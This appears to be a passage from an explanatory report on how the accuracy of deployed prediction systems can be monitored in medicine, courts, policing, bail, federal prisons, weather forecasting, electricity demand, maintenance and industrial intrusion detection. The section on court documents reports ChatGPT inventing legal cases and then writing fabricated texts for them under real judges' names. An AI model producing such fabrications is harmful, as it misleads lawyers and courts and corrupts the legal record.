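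If all hospitals were the same size and AI wrote half the notes in 31.5% of them, roughly 16% of new notes would come from AI. That is less than in the mildest mixed experiment, where 25% of the reports were artificial and perplexity rose from about 5.4 to 6.2. But developers often train a medical model on records from one hospital. If AI drafts most of that hospital's notes, its records could be closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

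Hospitals could replace this guess with a measurement only if they marked AI-written text when it enters the record. He and colleagues call for permanent tags, and the article on chest X-rays recommends labelling AI reports so that patients know. A yes-or-no tag would not be enough for notes that a doctor has edited. If a physician rewrites 57% of a draft, as in the discharge summary test, the note mixes human and AI text, and a developer would need to know which parts the physician changed.

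This information would be hard to add later. Medical notes are full of standard phrases and headings, and repeated templates like these probably caused many of the false alarms that Visokay and colleagues found on the web.

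## Why is legal prediction especially hard to test?

A system that predicts how a court will rule can only be checked against the ruling, which is itself a human decision. There is no equivalent of the biopsy that a pathologist can examine to find out whether a system was right about a tumour. A correct forecast shows that the system anticipated the judge, but not that the judge got the law right. A higher court may later reverse the ruling, but that is another human decision, and many losing parties never appeal.

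The judge may also have seen the forecast. Suppose a tool's forecasts match 70% of rulings when judges don't see them. The court then starts showing judges the forecasts, and they follow the tool in half of all cases and decide the other half as before. The tool now matches every ruling in the first half and 70% in the second, so its measured accuracy is 85%, although the tool hasn't improved.

The same effect can hide a decline. Suppose the law changes so that the tool would match only 60% of rulings unaided, but the judges have got used to it and now follow it in 62.5% of cases. Its measured accuracy is still 85%. To learn the unaided figure, the court would need its judges to record a provisional decision before seeing the forecast, much as Adam and colleagues suggest for doctors.

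Changes in the law are a common cause of drift. Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, expects prediction to work where the law is fairly static and to fail where the law and people's conduct keep changing. He compares this to the board game Go. If someone changed the rules so that players could capture pieces only at the edges of the board, a human champion would easily beat the program AlphaGo until its developers retrained it. The essay is theoretical and doesn't test the claim on court data.

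### Bail

Forecasts of conduct are easier to test in one respect, because a released defendant either commits another offence or doesn't. But courts usually have to rely on a substitute label, such as a new arrest or a missed hearing. *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2023) points out that some defendants miss a hearing only because they are unclear about the date, and that a text message can prevent many of these absences. A court that starts sending reminders therefore changes the labels without changing the defendants' records that the tool uses.

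Bail decisions also produce selective labels, since courts see reoffending only among the people they release. If a tool would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody can check whether the tool was right. Researchers could assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, but the judge may have jailed them for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat made at the hearing.

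Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) worked around this in *The Selective Labels Problem* by using differences in how often judges release people. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants.

1. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 reoffend. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 reoffend.
2. Researchers use the algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 900 by risk, and on paper they jail the 200 with the highest risk.
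3. This leaves 700 people free, as many as the strict judge released. If 80 of the 200 did reoffend, 100 reoffenders remain.
4. The algorithm's 100 reoffenders are fewer than the strict judge's 120, and every outcome in the comparison is on record.

The comparison is fair only if the two judges see similar defendants, for instance when the court assigns cases at random. It can test only policies stricter than the lenient judge's, because nobody knows what her 100 jailed defendants would have done if released. It may also give the algorithm credit for her skill. If she is unusually good at spotting dangerous people, she has already removed them from the group the algorithm ranks.

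*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to bail decisions in New York City. It estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Comparing judges was not enough to produce these figures, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the paper also had to estimate how those people would behave.

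Tools in use have performed less well. Kapoor and colleagues describe the evidence on COMPAS, a widely used American tool that predicts reoffending. A 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica put its accuracy at around 65% and found twice as many false positives for Black defendants as for white ones. A later study found that people with no background in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately, as did an algorithm that used only age and the number of prior arrests.

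A tool trained on national data can also be wrong about a particular place. According to Kapoor and colleagues, courts in over half of American states use the Public Safety Assessment, which its developers trained on 1.5 million cases from across the country. In Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending is a tenth of the rate in those data. If the national data suggest a 10% risk for some group, the true risk in Cook County might be nearer 1%.

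### A prison tool that the law requires officials to check

PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), the risk tool used in US federal prisons, has been checked unusually regularly. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Attorney General to review and validate the prisons' risk assessment system every year and publish the results. PATTERN adds up points for items such as age, criminal history and misconduct in prison, then places each prisoner in a minimum, low, medium or high risk category. Eligible prisoners who take part in approved programmes earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of participation. Those who stay at minimum or low risk earn 15 days, which adds up to about 60 extra days over a year.

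The Department of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, published in January 2021, documented mistakes in how the developers of the tool, PATTERN, had scored, coded and defined some of its items. These mistakes were there from the start and were not caused by drift. The Bureau of Prisons corrected typing errors in the scoring forms, and the department rebuilt the tool as version 1.3, which it adopted in April 2022. Because PATTERN had been in use since January 2020, the flawed weights affected prisoners for more than two years.

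The fourth review is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The tool, PATTERN, has four versions, which predict any reoffending and violent reoffending separately for men and women. The table combines the minimum and low risk categories, and the medium and high risk categories.

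| Version | AUROC | Rearrested within three years, higher-risk group | Rearrested within three years, lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, any offence | 0.775 | 68% | 27% |
| Men, violent offence | 0.770 | 32% | 8% |
| Women, any offence | 0.776 | 61% | 25% |
| Women, violent offence | 0.745 | 18% | 5% |

The count for "any offence" also includes people who returned to federal custody without a new arrest. The tool clearly separates the two groups, but two-thirds of the men it placed in the higher-risk group for violence had no violent arrest in three years.

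There is little sign of an overall decline. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* gives AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for version 1.3. The lowest figure in the 2024 table, for violence by women, is based on only 285 women who reoffended, so its margin of error runs from 0.718 to 0.772.

Calibration between racial groups did get worse, which a manager who monitored only the AUROC would have missed. On the "any offence" version, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and the National Institute of Justice reports that this gap has continued to grow. For Black women, the gap grew from 6.9 points among people released in 2018 to 7.9 points a year later. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score.

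These gaps also depend on the label, which is mostly arrest rather than conviction. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, PATTERN exaggerates their risk by more than the measured amount. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect reconviction data, but a year later the National Institute of Justice didn't know when the data would be ready.

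The reviews covered only people who had left prison before PATTERN came into use, and researchers calculated their scores afterwards from old records. No one could have acted on the scores, so the labels are independent of them. But the reviews can't show how well PATTERN has worked since the scores began to affect release dates. Prisoners now have a reason to complete programmes to lower their scores, so completing a programme may no longer predict what it used to.

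The tool in use also differs slightly from the one in the reviews. The researchers counted prisoners on a waiting list for education as not taking part, while the Bureau of Prisons counts them as participants and so gives them a better score. This matters more because the Bureau's waiting lists are unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found inaccuracies in them and in the data on programme participation. In July 2026 the Bureau told the auditors it had improved its monitoring of programme data, but they still want it to make the data accurate across all programmes. GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026) also reports that the Bureau didn't complete all its risk assessments on time.

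The next review was due to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, some of them after PATTERN came into use. The National Institute of Justice warned that the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 might have changed whom police arrested, which would make the results hard to interpret. In January 2026, 17 months after the fourth review appeared, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list, *AG Reports on FSA*, still included no newer revalidation of PATTERN.

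Outside checks are also scarce. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) is presented in its abstract as the first external validation of PATTERN, but Labrecque and Hester are the consultants the government hired for its own reviews.

### How police records can feed on themselves

PATTERN's reviews use labels from before anyone acted on its scores. A predictive policing system soon loses that advantage, because it sends officers to particular areas and then learns from the crimes they discover there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls, where red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B.

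1. Each day, draw a ball at random and send the only police officer to the area with that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.
4. Repeat this the next day with the new mix of balls.

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 600 red balls and 400 black ones because police used to patrol A more heavily. The share of red balls will stay close to 60% however long the process runs, rather than moving toward 50%, and the officer will keep going to A on about 60% of days.

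If the rates differ, the officer eventually visits only one area. Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, the next ball added has a 52.4% chance of being black, which is the correct share for B. But once 52.4% of the balls are black, the officer visits B more often, and the chance rises to 54.8%. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share keeps rising towards 100%.

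With rates as close as 10% and 11%, this result would emerge extremely slowly, though it is often cited as if it would happen quickly. If there were 100 balls of each colour at the start, police would typically have to discover about 14,000 more crimes before B's share reached even 60%. The loop runs faster if the rates are further apart or if the system discards old records, as real systems do. In a simulation based on two areas of Oakland, California, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols. When 1% of the balls were removed each day, its share approached 100% within 1,000 simulated days.

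Crimes that residents report greatly weaken the feedback loop, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, fairly close to the correct 56.7%. However, when they simulated PredPol, a commercial system, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes in its data.

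The correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes. After an officer discovers a crime, the system draws a second ball and adds a new ball for the crime only if the second ball is the other colour. Suppose the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B, and the crime rate is 10% in both. Without the correction, the records would gain 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. With it, the system keeps a tenth of A's crimes and nine-tenths of B's, or nine from each. A police force can apply this filter to the data without changing the software. In simulations, PredPol's forecasts then moved around the correct ratio, though they remained noisy.

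The noise is expected, since the filter discarded 82 of the 100 crimes in that example. A force could instead keep every record but give less weight to crimes from areas it patrols often. Both methods require accurate records of where officers went.

A more serious objection is that the correction recovers the rate at which officers discover crime, which may not be the rate at which crime occurs. Suppose drug use is equally common in both areas, but people in A use drugs on the street and people in B use them at home. If officers discover twice as many offences per visit in A, the corrected system will send two-thirds of patrols to A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail when discovered or reported crime doesn't match true crime. Their model also assumes that patrols don't deter crime. If they do, a heavily patrolled area will look safer than it would be without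 the patrols, just as an alarm about a patient can look wrong because the patient was treated.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. It shows that a system trained mainly on discovered crime can't be tested on its own records, but it doesn't show how far any city's patrols have drifted. A system that uses only crimes reported by victims would avoid this particular loop, as long as patrols don't affect what people report.

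### Predicting a verdict from a text that contains it

Many researchers have claimed they can predict court judgments from text. Kapoor and colleagues discuss a review by Medvedeva and others, who found that the vast majority of these papers don't predict judgments at all. Their models take as input the text of the final judgment, which includes the verdict. This mistake is called leakage. Accuracy was much lower in the few papers that avoided it.

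Large language models can have the same problem even when researchers remove the verdict from the text, because the training data may include accounts of the case. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from programming. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved ten out of ten easy problems published before its training data ended, but none of ten recent ones. A test on old court cases still can't distinguish prediction from memory, even for newer and far more capable models. A fair test needs cases that courts decided after the model's training data ended, which means waiting for new rulings.

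Even without leakage, the documents may not contain what decided the case. A judge may have thousands of pages of evidence and can question the people involved, while the model is given only a summary. Any one jurisdiction also has few past cases, and its judges, precedents and statutes change.

Kapoor and colleagues think narrower tasks are easier to evaluate. The US Social Security Administration uses a simple program to find likely mistakes in benefits decisions, such as a refusal that ignores a medical problem the applicant mentioned. The program needs only the application and the decision to spot this mistake, and a lawyer can check its answer by reading the same two documents, without having to predict what a judge will do.

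Some narrow tasks still need a sensible baseline. Kapoor and colleagues suggest using AI to find common errors in patent applications, and note that over 86% of applications receive at least one non-final rejection. A program that predicted a rejection for every application, without analyzing any of them, would be right over 86% of the time.

### Invented cases in court documents

Court documents can also contain false information from AI. *AI Cannibalism and the Law* (Cyphert, Perl and Tu, 2024) describes how lawyers in New York filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the opposing lawyers asked for copies, the New York lawyers went back to ChatGPT, which wrote texts for the cases under the names of real judges. The court punished the New York lawyers. In 2023 an appeals court in Texas also received a brief with apparently invented cases, and Colorado suspended a lawyer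 for a year and a day for conduct that included citing false cases from ChatGPT.

An error in a judge's order is worse for the record, since other courts may rely on the order and developers are likely to trust it as a source. In October 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley published letters from two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, about orders they had withdrawn that summer because of serious errors, including invented quotations. An intern in one judge's office and a law clerk in the other's had used generative AI, and both orders had gone out without the usual review. These two cases confirm that the problem exists, but we can't tell much from them about how common it is, because an invented quotation is discovered only if someone looks it up.

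Lawsuits have an advantage over medicine in catching errors because the opposing side has its own lawyers and a strong reason to check citations, which is how the New York case came to light. This protection is weaker when one side has no lawyer or lacks the time to check. Some judges have added their own checks. For example, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI for a filing or that a person had checked whatever it wrote.

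### Will legal AI learn from legal AI?

Lawyers use language models to draft documents, and Cyphert and colleagues worry that when those documents become training data, later models will invent more cases and repeat existing biases more strongly. They base this worry on early experiments on model collapse, and they note that one of the main studies had tested only image generators and hadn't yet been peer reviewed.

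They also argue that the law could stagnate even without collapse. Appeal lawyers sometimes win by persuading a court to read the law in a new way. A model trained on existing law tends to suggest arguments that people have already made, so lawyers who rely on it may propose fewer new ones. Courts could then drift towards treating each case as having one correct answer fixed by past decisions.

The invented citations are well documented, but the collapse of legal models and the stagnation of law are still fears. Cyphert and colleagues don't measure how much of the legal record AI has written, or whether lawyers' arguments have become less varied. The experiments on accumulated data give some reason to doubt that legal models will collapse, because courts keep their old judgments. Judgments are also dated, so developers can easily separate those written before ChatGPT from later ones.

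Old judgments don't help a model predict rulings under a new statute, and AI may have helped write recent ones. If a judge asked a model for a draft and signed it with few changes, the ruling would enter the record as a human decision. A developer who later tested a similar model on that ruling would partly be measuring how closely its output matched the earlier model's.

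## Where does monitoring work or fail in critical infrastructure?

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts within days against readings from thermometers and balloons, which the forecasts cannot influence. Monitoring is harder for companies that run power grids, generators and water plants, because the outcomes they predict either take longer to arrive or change when people respond to the prediction.

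| Task | What gives the answer | How soon | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Weather stations, balloons, buoys, satellites | Hours to days | Forecasters often score against another model's estimate |
| Electricity demand forecasting | Meters | Hours | Customers respond to prices and requests |
| Predictive maintenance | A breakdown, or an inspection of the replaced part | Days to months | A repair prevents the failure that would have confirmed the alarm |
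| Intrusion detection | A confirmed attack | Possibly never | Real attacks are rare |

### Weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two global forecasting systems side by side. The older one, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), calculates the weather from physical equations. The newer one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), is a neural network that became fully operational in February 2025. It predicts the atmosphere's state six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago, then uses that prediction as input for the next step.

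ECMWF scores both systems against direct measurements, as Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*. For temperatures near the ground, it compares each weather station's reading with the forecast for the nearest grid point. The ground in the model is often higher or lower than the station, so ECMWF corrects for the difference at 0.65 degrees per 100 metres. Balloons supply measurements from higher up, and buoys supply wave heights.

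On these tests, AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5% to 15% smaller than those of the IFS, according to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*. Its wave forecasts were also about 10% more accurate than those of ECMWF's physics-based wave model when checked against buoys and satellites, according to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026).

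Instruments don't cover the whole planet, so forecasters also score forecasts against an analysis, an estimate of the entire atmosphere at one moment. ECMWF makes an analysis by correcting a short IFS forecast with observations, so the result is partly a model's output. AIFS was also trained on analyses, first on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and then on IFS analyses from 2019 and 2020 (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS*). It also starts every forecast from an IFS analysis.

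This can distort a score. Suppose the true wind speed is 10 metres per second, and the IFS forecasts 11.2 because it is always 1.2 too high at that place. If the analysis gives two-thirds of the weight to the IFS and one-third to a correct observation, its value is 10.8. The IFS forecast is off by 0.4 when scored against this analysis, while a perfect forecast is off by 0.8.

Lang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real scores. For wind speed about 1.5 kilometres up, AIFS was worse than the IFS one day ahead when scored against analyses, but not when scored against balloon measurements. They suggest that IFS forecasts may stay correlated with IFS analyses for some time. The choice of label also changes the ranking in comparisons between forecasting centres. ECMWF's short-range forecasts of low-level tropical winds weren't the best when each centre used its own analysis, but they had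 the smallest overall error against observations.

Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* that developers both train and test AI weather models mainly on ERA5. A model can therefore score well by repeating ERA5's mistakes. Tropical cyclones may be an example. AIFS predicts their paths better than the IFS but makes them too weak, and Lang and colleagues suggest this is partly because ERA5 and the IFS analyses also make them too weak.

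### Rare storms and slow decline

Average error can also hide poor forecasts of storms. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 30 metres per second to one town and 10 to another, and nobody can tell which town will get the stronger winds. A forecast that picks a town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 at both towns otherwise, so its mean squared error is 200. A forecast of 20 for both towns is always wrong by 10, so its mean squared error is 100. The blurred forecast scores better even though neither town will get winds of 20.

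Lang and colleagues trained AIFS to minimise mean squared error, and its longer-range forecasts are visibly smoother than those of the IFS. Bröcker and colleagues describe a study of Storm Ciarán, which hit the United Kingdom and Europe in November 2023. In that study, AI models generally predicted the storm's path correctly but not the strength of its winds. Newer AI systems that produce many alternative forecasts show very little smoothing.

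ECMWF has a good way to tell whether its forecasts are getting worse because of the system or because the weather is harder to predict. It also scores forecasts from the system behind ERA5, which it keeps unchanged. When rainfall forecasts began to get worse in 2022, the ERA5 forecasts did too, so Haiden and colleagues attributed the decline to the weather.

AIFS may still be losing some skill. Haiden and colleagues report that the machine learning systems are about a third of a day ahead of the IFS, and that this lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain them on recent analyses. The lead shrinks partly because the IFS is improving. But in October 2025 ECMWF's technical advisory committee also noted a small drop in skill over 12 months in AIFS and several similar systems, without giving a cause.

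Upgrades to the IFS could contribute, because they change the analyses that AIFS starts from. AI weather models can lose skill when their starting analyses come from a different system than the one they learned from, according to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026). Retraining may help. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), researchers used AIFS to steer a physics-based model. Forecasts improved by up to 10% when the final stage of AIFS's training covered 2016 to 2023 instead of 2016 to 2020, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the data was newer or because there was more of it.

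### Electricity demand

Grid operators have to match supply to demand from minute to minute, so they forecast demand and then read the meters. They find out within hours if a forecast was wrong, but they may not have a better model.

EDF, the main French electricity provider, forecasts demand with a generalised additive model, which adds up separate effects for factors such as the day of the week, the time of year and the temperature. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) compares several ways of adapting a model of this type, trained on data from 2012 to August 2019, to the lockdown of March 2020. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

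| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Treat every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Apply the changes seen in Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Update continuously, with a sudden break at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted mix of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The unchanged model kept predicting too much demand, although its inputs included actual demand from the day before and the week before. Experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

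Italy had locked down a week before France, so Italian data helped forecast French electricity demand before France had lockdown data of its own. Over the first two days, the typical error was 1,984 megawatts with the Italian adjustment and 3,005 without it. The adjustment later made the forecasts worse because demand recovered faster in Italy than in France.

The Saturday model was poor on its own, but combining it with the other models cut the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. It predicted too little demand and the others predicted too much, so their errors partly cancelled.

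These results benefit from hindsight. Obst and colleagues ran the methods on past records, used actual temperatures instead of forecasts, and knew when to signal the change in behaviour to the models. They don't report how accurate the experts' manual corrections were.

Grid operators elsewhere also misjudged demand. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reports that California's grid operator overestimated demand by 1.28% in April 2019 and by 5.39% a year later. In Germany, forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high. A German manager who tracked only the size of the average error would have seen it shrink during the lockdown.

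Data on the cause of a change in electricity demand can improve forecasts. In *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021), adding data on people's movements made lockdown forecasts about 25% to 40% more accurate. Relying on the latest demand can make forecasts worse if the change is temporary. In *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024), year-ahead forecasts made in spring 2020 were too low for much of the following year because they projected that demand would stay near its lockdown level.

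Meter readings also stop being an independent check on a forecast when the forecast changes demand, which is another case of performativity. Suppose an operator correctly forecasts a peak of 80 gigawatts and pays factories to use 2 gigawatts less. The meters then show 78, and the forecast appears 2.6% too high, nearly twice the French model's normal error. To score it fairly, the operator has to estimate how much the factories would have used without the request. Scoring only the hours without requests would avoid this estimate but leave out the highest peaks, when accuracy matters most. Obst and colleagues list such requests, known as demand response, among the uses of forecasts, but don't measure how much they distort the scores.

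### Predictive maintenance

A predictive maintenance system uses sensor readings, such as vibration and temperature, to warn that a machine will soon fail. If engineers replace a part and the machine keeps running, they can't tell whether the part was about to fail or would have lasted for years.

Suppose a company repairs every machine its system flags, and its log for the year shows 130 repairs and 20 failures. At least two very different systems could have produced that log.

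| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that were coming | 100 | 60 |
| Repairs that prevented a failure | 80 | 40 |
| Unnecessary repairs | 50 | 90 |
| Failures the system missed | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 62% | 31% |

The possible range is wider, from a sensitivity of zero if none of the 130 repairs were necessary to 87% if all of them were. This is the reverse of cancer screening, because everyone notices a breakdown that the monitoring missed, while false alarms stay hidden.

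The company can recover the missing labels by inspecting the parts it has removed. If an engineer takes apart 30 of the 130 replaced parts, chosen at random, she should find serious damage in about 18 with system A and about 9 with system B. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large. She shouldn't see the system's predictions first. Mixing in some parts that the company replaced on a routine schedule would also help, so that she doesn't expect every part to be faulty.

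Her judgement won't be perfect. If she recognises 90% of the parts that were about to fail but also condemns 10% of the sound ones, she would count 77 damaged parts in a full inspection with system A and 45 with system B, which is still enough to tell the systems apart. It's harder to tell whether a damaged part would have failed within the period the system predicted, since a cracked bearing might have lasted another year. Other faults, such as a loose connection, may disappear when someone takes the machine apart.

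In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. One example in the guidance is about maintenance. A fictional company wants an AI system to give 30 days' warning of generator failures. It will count the system as a success if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness rises by 10%.

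Those are sensible business targets, but they don't show whether a replaced part needed replacing. Downtime could also fall because the company bought better generators. The guidance names premature replacement as a risk and advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with that of real faults. Operators can't do this from a log like the one above without inspecting the parts.

### Attacks and faults in industrial control

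An intrusion detector watches a plant's control system for signs of an attack. Many detectors learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when something differs from it. Most plants have never had a confirmed attack, so their operators can't measure what share of attacks the detector would catch. Ten years without an alarm could mean that nobody attacked or that the detector missed the attacks.

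Researchers therefore stage attacks. Many use SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant built for research. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes an event in which teams attacked SWaT while two detectors checked for violations of the plant's normal physical rules. For example, a tank's water level should rise if water flows in and none flows out.

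Even at a staged event, the labels were incomplete. The judges recorded only the attacks that achieved their aim, so when a detector raised an alarm at another time, the researchers couldn't be sure whether it was false. They reported no false alarms in normal operation afterwards, but they didn't count alarms caused by the plant's motorised valves, some of which failed from time to time. The detectors couldn't tell a faulty valve from an attack. Leaving these alarms out of the count is reasonable for an operator who wants to know about both faults and attacks, but a security team could spend a lot of time investigating broken valves.

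Staged tests also make alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector checks the plant every minute and raises an alarm in 90% of the minutes when an attack is under way and in 0.1% of normal minutes. If attacks take up a tenth of the test, 99% of its alarms are correct. If a real plant has a single one-hour attack in ten years, the detector raises about 5,300 alarms over that period, and about 1% of them are correct. Operators who get ten false alarms a week may well stop investigating them.

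A detector may also recognise only the attacks it has already seen. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) examined machine learning detectors whose developers had trained and tested them on the same kinds of attack. When some attacks were withheld from training, the detectors did well only on the kinds they had seen, so high scores in earlier papers were weak evidence that a detector would catch new attacks. Withholding attacks is closer to real use than the original tests, but it doesn't show how a detector copes with worn valves and new equipment years later, or with a different plant. That would take tests of the same detector on later data or at another plant, which seem to be scarce.

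Researchers still rely on SWaT about a decade after it opened. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) used it to compare eleven detectors after contaminating their training data. Contamination matters for long-term monitoring because when a plant retrains its detector on recent data, that data may include an attack nobody noticed, which the new detector could learn to treat as normal.

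### Can operators still take over?

When forecasts failed in France, EDF had experts who could correct them. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It presents this as a risk, not an effect measured in power stations or water plants. The evidence from colonoscopy is too mixed, and colonoscopy too different from control room work, to predict how quickly an operator would lose skill.

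The guidance recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. These checks are useful for monitoring as well as in emergencies. An engineer who judges a pump's condition by ear before seeing the AI's prediction produces an independent label, as long as the AI doesn't use the same sound or vibration data.

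CISA also argues that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training, but that depends on which tasks they do. An operator who approves the AI's recommendation every day may get no practice in starting a turbine by hand.

Another recommendation is to set thresholds at which a plant goes back to a system without AI, for instance when the AI's outputs get too poor. A grid operator can easily apply such a threshold, because meters show the forecast error every day. A maintenance team can't apply one for sensitivity unless it inspects replaced parts, and a security team would need regular staged attacks. In CISA's example of monitoring a maintenance system, an algorithm looks for unusual values in the predicted downtime. Like other checks that use no labels, this could miss a new kind of fault.

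The agencies are more cautious about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

### Do these systems spoil one another's data?

None of these studies documents infrastructure systems getting worse by learning from one another. This is only weak reassurance, because most of them didn't look for it.

Weather forecasting comes closest to the conditions for a loop in which AI systems learn from one another. *HealDA* (2026) points out that leading AI weather models still depend on traditional systems for the analyses that start their forecasts. The AI system it describes, also called HealDA, produces such analyses, and researchers have already used them to start forecasts with other AI models. If developers trained new models on AI-made analyses, errors could pass from one generation to the next.

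New observations correct each weather analysis, and even a small, steady supply of real data can prevent the worst forms of model collapse. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) gives some support for this. It reports the errors in analyses made with a physics-based model after machine learning was added. High in the atmosphere, training on ERA5 cut the average error by 35.3%. Training on less accurate analyses from the physics-based model cut it by only 17.9%, and retraining increased the reduction slightly, to 19.9%. That small gain from one retraining doesn't show what would happen after ten.

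Errors in weather models can also affect the power grid, because demand forecasts use predicted temperatures. Obst and colleagues' test didn't include these errors because it used recorded temperatures. The errors wouldn't return to the weather model, since electricity demand has no effect on its training data. A feedback loop is more likely in electricity markets, where companies that trade on price predictions could affect one another's models, like the investment companies in Sculley and colleagues' example.

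## Which monitoring designs keep an independent check?

An engineer can take apart a sample of replaced pumps to see whether they needed replacing. Hospitals and payment companies need their own ways to get labels that don't depend on the system. These methods always have a drawback, usually that they take up experts' time or that some people don't get the benefit of the prediction.

### Random audits of cleared cases

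In a random audit, an expert reads a random sample of cleared scans without seeing the system's output. In the screening example, the system clears about 94,000 scans a year. An audit of 1,000 of these should find about one missed case before the decline and two after it, but either number could easily occur by chance in either year.

The number of readings needed to tell the two rates apart is

n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

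Here p₀ and p₁ are the miss rates before and after the decline. Setting z_α to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z_β to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the decline. With rates of 0.106% and 0.212%, n is about 7,600. The expert would expect to find 8 missed cases if nothing had changed and 16 if the rate had doubled, so the hospital would investigate if she found 13 or more. (The formula uses a normal approximation. The exact chance of a false alarm at 13 is nearly 7%.)

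At one scan a minute, this takes 127 hours. It also assumes the hospital already knows the old miss rate. If the hospital has to estimate that rate from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs about 17,500 readings.

The number of scans a hospital must re-read depends on how rare misses are, not on the hospital's size. A clinic that clears 10,000 scans a year would have to re-read three-quarters of them, so small clinics would do better to pool their audits.

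Hospitals can reduce the work by sampling more heavily among scans that the system nearly flagged. Suppose the tenth of cleared scans closest to the threshold contains 80% of the missed cases, both before and after the decline. The expert takes half of her readings from that tenth and half from the rest. To estimate the total number of missed cases, the hospital multiplies each one she finds by the number of cleared scans it represents, about 5 near the threshold and 43 elsewhere. About 3,900 readings are now enough.

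This works less well if the system starts making confident mistakes. If the 100 extra missed tumours all get very low scores, they are in the other nine-tenths, where the expert would find about three missed cases in 1,950 readings. The chance of detecting the decline falls from about 80% to 70%. If she read only scans near the threshold, she would see no change.

The hospital could instead sample more heavily from patients with a worrying medical history, which doesn't depend on the system's score. New York's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed something similar for Pap smears, cell samples taken to look for signs of cervical cancer. Laboratories would re-examine at least 10% of the smears they had read as negative, chosen at random but including women at increased risk. The re-examined smears would count towards staff workload limits, which makes it harder for a laboratory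 to add the audit on top of a full workload.

### When the auditor misses things too

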